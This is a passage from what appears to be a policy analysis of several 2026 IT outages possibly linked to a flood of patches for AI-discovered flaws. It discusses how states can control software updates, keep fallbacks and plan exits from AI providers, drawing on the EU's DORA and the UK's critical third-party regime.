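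Microsoft (2026) traced its outage to a Windows defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its systems could normally have handled these conditions together, but with the defect the servers stopped responding. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the outage reached 74 countries.

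Microsoft says AI did not cause the outage. It has not explained the purpose of the summer update that introduced the defect, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the update closed a security flaw.

Microsoft's list of affected services includes Defender, its security product, and Intune, which organisations use to manage their computers. A government that relied on both could have had trouble with email, security and sending out repairs at the same time, although the fault was in none of the three products.

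The cause of the FAA outage is still disputed. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's network, blamed two incompatible types of router and a recent change from copper to fibre cable. Together they set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). The outage disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

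The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, named a device from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) as the trigger. HPE replied that its device was not a router and had worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, according to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026). EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites a person familiar with the inquiry who said investigators had not yet settled on a cause. None of these accounts involves a security patch.

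### Who blames patches for AI-found flaws

The NSA's outage has the best-supported link to patching. In October, the US government had warned of serious flaws in PHP, which runs many of the world's websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not restarted as expected after staff patched them. Several other sources gave CBS News the same explanation (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*).

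It is less certain that AI found the flaw or that the NSA rushed the repair. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that AI helped find the PHP flaws, but Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that nobody had established this for the flaw behind the outage. The NSA said its network went down during scheduled routine maintenance, which does not sound like an emergency.

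The banks are a more doubtful case. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini (*'A failure of implementation'*, 2026) that botched patches were linked to the banking outages as well as the NSA's. The Washington Sun, citing three anonymous sources, reported that bank executives had privately told members of Congress much the same. Stanciuc, who summarised that report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026), noted that her own publication had not verified it.

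JPMorgan has publicly mentioned only a software bug. Both accounts could be true, since a patch can introduce a bug or expose an old one. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) report in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that the bank called the outage "a Chase-only issue" and said other banks slowed down only when dealing with Chase. Forlini lists Bank of America among the banks with outages that week, but Bussewitz and Sweet found that its own services were working on the day of Chase's outage.

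Some coverage claimed more than this evidence supports. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) put the Microsoft and FAA failures under the same headline, although neither organisation has attributed its failure to a patch for a flaw found by AI. It also quotes Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, who instead said that new technology was overwhelming very old computer systems. His explanation fits the FAA better, since its network dates from 2002.

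### Separate failures under the same pressure

The November outages began in different systems belonging to different organisations, and nobody has found a fault they shared. They were not a case of one provider's update failing everywhere. Microsoft's outage hit customers in many countries at once, but it started in an email service and does not explain why the NSA's network failed five days later. The trouble at JPMorgan was a small cascade that spread to other banks only through payments they exchanged with it.

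However, many organisations were under pressure to install more patches than usual. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Forlini reports that Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security software company Palo Alto Networks, blamed some of the outages on a "deluge of patches".

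This kind of pressure can produce a cluster of failures without any shared fault. If each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, an organisation that installs 170 fixes in a month has a 1.7% chance of having one. With 1,400 fixes, the chance is 13%. If twenty such organisations fail independently, that increase in fixes raises the chance that five or more have an outage in the same month from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 9.

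Real organisations don't install every fix, and Microsoft bundles many into one update, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show why a bad month is weak evidence of a common cause and why diversity would not have solved this problem. A state that moved its ministries to ten different providers would still have to install all those patches, probably with the same staff.

PHP shows that the same repairs can have different results in different places. Organisations around the world patched it after the October warning, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues mention only limited outages and delays. But NSA staff lost normal use of an internal network for about three days. Something about the agency's own systems must have made the difference, although the agency has not said what.

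Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told Forlini that he expects the pressure to ease, because the number of flaws found and patched should peak and then fall as developers fix the underlying problems. He compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse. He may be right about old software, but AI also writes a great deal of new code, and the experiments with AI programmers suggest that this code has flaws too. Until the peak passes, staff will often have to choose between a patch they have not tested and a flaw that attackers know about.

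### What a state needs to refuse an update or survive one

A state needs control over an update's timing before it can refuse the update. The right to delay should cover detection content as well as program code, since CrowdStrike's customers in 2024 could delay only the code. For a hosted model, the state needs the provider to promise to keep the old version running for a set time after introducing a new one.

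Control also lets a state stop a change that has begun to go wrong. Richardson (2026) reported in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* that the FAA halted the installation of new routers after its outage. The agency could do this because the routers were being installed at its own sites, one after another. A state cannot halt a change that a provider makes to a hosted service for all its customers at once.

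A state needs an earlier version to return to if it installs a bad update, so it should keep copies of the program, its settings and the data it uses somewhere the provider cannot alter them. But a well-designed sensor rejects old releases, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known flaw. The state therefore needs an agreed way to get an old version approved quickly, for example by the same group of key holders that approves new ones.

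Going back also reopens every flaw that the newer version fixed. This matters little if the bad update is only hours old. But if the fault has been there for four months, as Microsoft's had been, the last safe version lacks four months of security fixes. A state in that position would do better to keep the new version and disable the faulty part, if the provider can tell it how.

A state needs trained staff to make both decisions and to carry out manual repairs like those after the CrowdStrike outage. Few ministries in small countries have dozens of technicians to spare, so they might arrange to borrow some from banks or universities. Staff also need to practise judging updates for themselves. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch often sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects.

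Finally, a state needs a fallback for when the provider's service fails. This might mean running the last trusted detection rules, cutting sensitive networks off from the internet, and having analysts read the most important alerts themselves. Attacks would be easier than usual, but the state would still have some protection.

The NSA used a simple fallback of this kind. Logging in put the heaviest load on its recovering network, so the agency staggered staff arrivals and at first kept most non-essential employees away, according to Matishak. His sources said that classified national security work continued. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the outage interrupted work at the agency's site in Georgia, but that intelligence operations there continued without harm. These accounts come from people close to the agency, which has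 reason to play down the damage.

Rehearsals can reveal problems that planners missed. A ministry that switches off its email service for a day may find that it can't reach its emergency contact list because the list is stored in someone's inbox. It should also practise restarting everything at once, because a network that normally runs well can fail when thousands of people log in together. The NSA's login problem and Microsoft's overloaded servers suggest that recovery needs spare capacity as well as a working fix.

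### When a government cuts off access

A state may need a fallback for only a few days after a software fault, but a political decision can stop a service for much longer. DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the White House imposed limits amid a supply-chain dispute involving the company. The model had not failed, so repairing it or returning to an earlier version would not have restored the agency's access.

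The loss came while the Five Eyes alliance was warning that frontier AI could speed up cyberattacks as well as cyber defence. It also affected an agency of the provider's own government. A foreign ministry has even less influence in Washington, so it would be unwise to expect better treatment. The EU's cybersecurity agency got the same model about three months late, so a two-week fallback would not have been enough.

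For an interruption like this, a state needs an exit plan to move the work to another provider or to a model that the state runs itself. An exit takes longer to prepare than a fallback, because staff have to connect the replacement to the state's systems and learn to use it. The state also needs to test whether hospitals and ministries can keep running for the week on the fallback, and whether the replacement catches enough attacks to be worth keeping.

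### What finance already requires

Banks have for years had to plan for losing a technology supplier, and European law is now fairly specific about it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The UK's regime for critical third parties took effect the same month and applies to suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten financial stability.

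| | EU: DORA | UK: critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who has most of the duties | The financial firm | The designated supplier |
| Updates and other changes | The firm must test and approve changes to its systems | The supplier must assess, test and approve changes to its important services |
| Leaving a supplier | The firm must have a tested exit plan for services that support critical functions, and the contract must allow time to move | The supplier must be able to support an orderly end to the service or its transfer |
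| Rehearsal | The firm must test its continuity plans at least once a year | The supplier must test itself against severe scenarios and practise its response to incidents with customers |
| Power over the supplier | EU supervisors can inspect critical suppliers and make recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can make firms stop using one | Regulators can give the supplier binding orders, and can restrict or ban its services to financial firms |

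The difference between the two laws is smaller than the table suggests, because British firms have exit and continuity duties under other rules, and DORA also puts the most important suppliers under EU supervision. Still, DORA mainly prepares each customer for a supplier's failure, while the British regime is meant to make that failure less likely and less damaging for everyone.

The British approach seems more useful to dependent states when an update is faulty, because a provider can test each detection file once for all of them. Twenty governments cannot each run those tests several times a day. A binding duty to test changes before release might well have prevented the CrowdStrike outage.

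DORA's approach is better for a withdrawal of access because it does not rely on the supplier's cooperation. Before firms sign a contract for a critical service, DORA also makes them consider whether they could easily replace the supplier and whether they already depend on it too much. A state could ask the same questions about a security vendor whose product runs on someone else's AI model.

Neither law could have kept Mythos 5 running in June. A contract may give a customer months to move elsewhere, but an American company must obey an export control directive. European supervisors have influence over suppliers who want to keep selling to European banks. A small state that receives its defensive AI under a treaty might have no such influence unless the treaty provides for it.

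An exit plan also needs an alternative to switch to. A bank that leaves one cloud company can usually move to another, but a state that has given up building frontier AI may find that every strong provider answers to one of two governments. Its most dependable alternative is probably a published model that it has already downloaded, which would be weaker but could not be switched off by anyone else. The state could run that model against staged attacks once a year, following the example of DORA's annual tests, to learn in advance how much protection it would lose.
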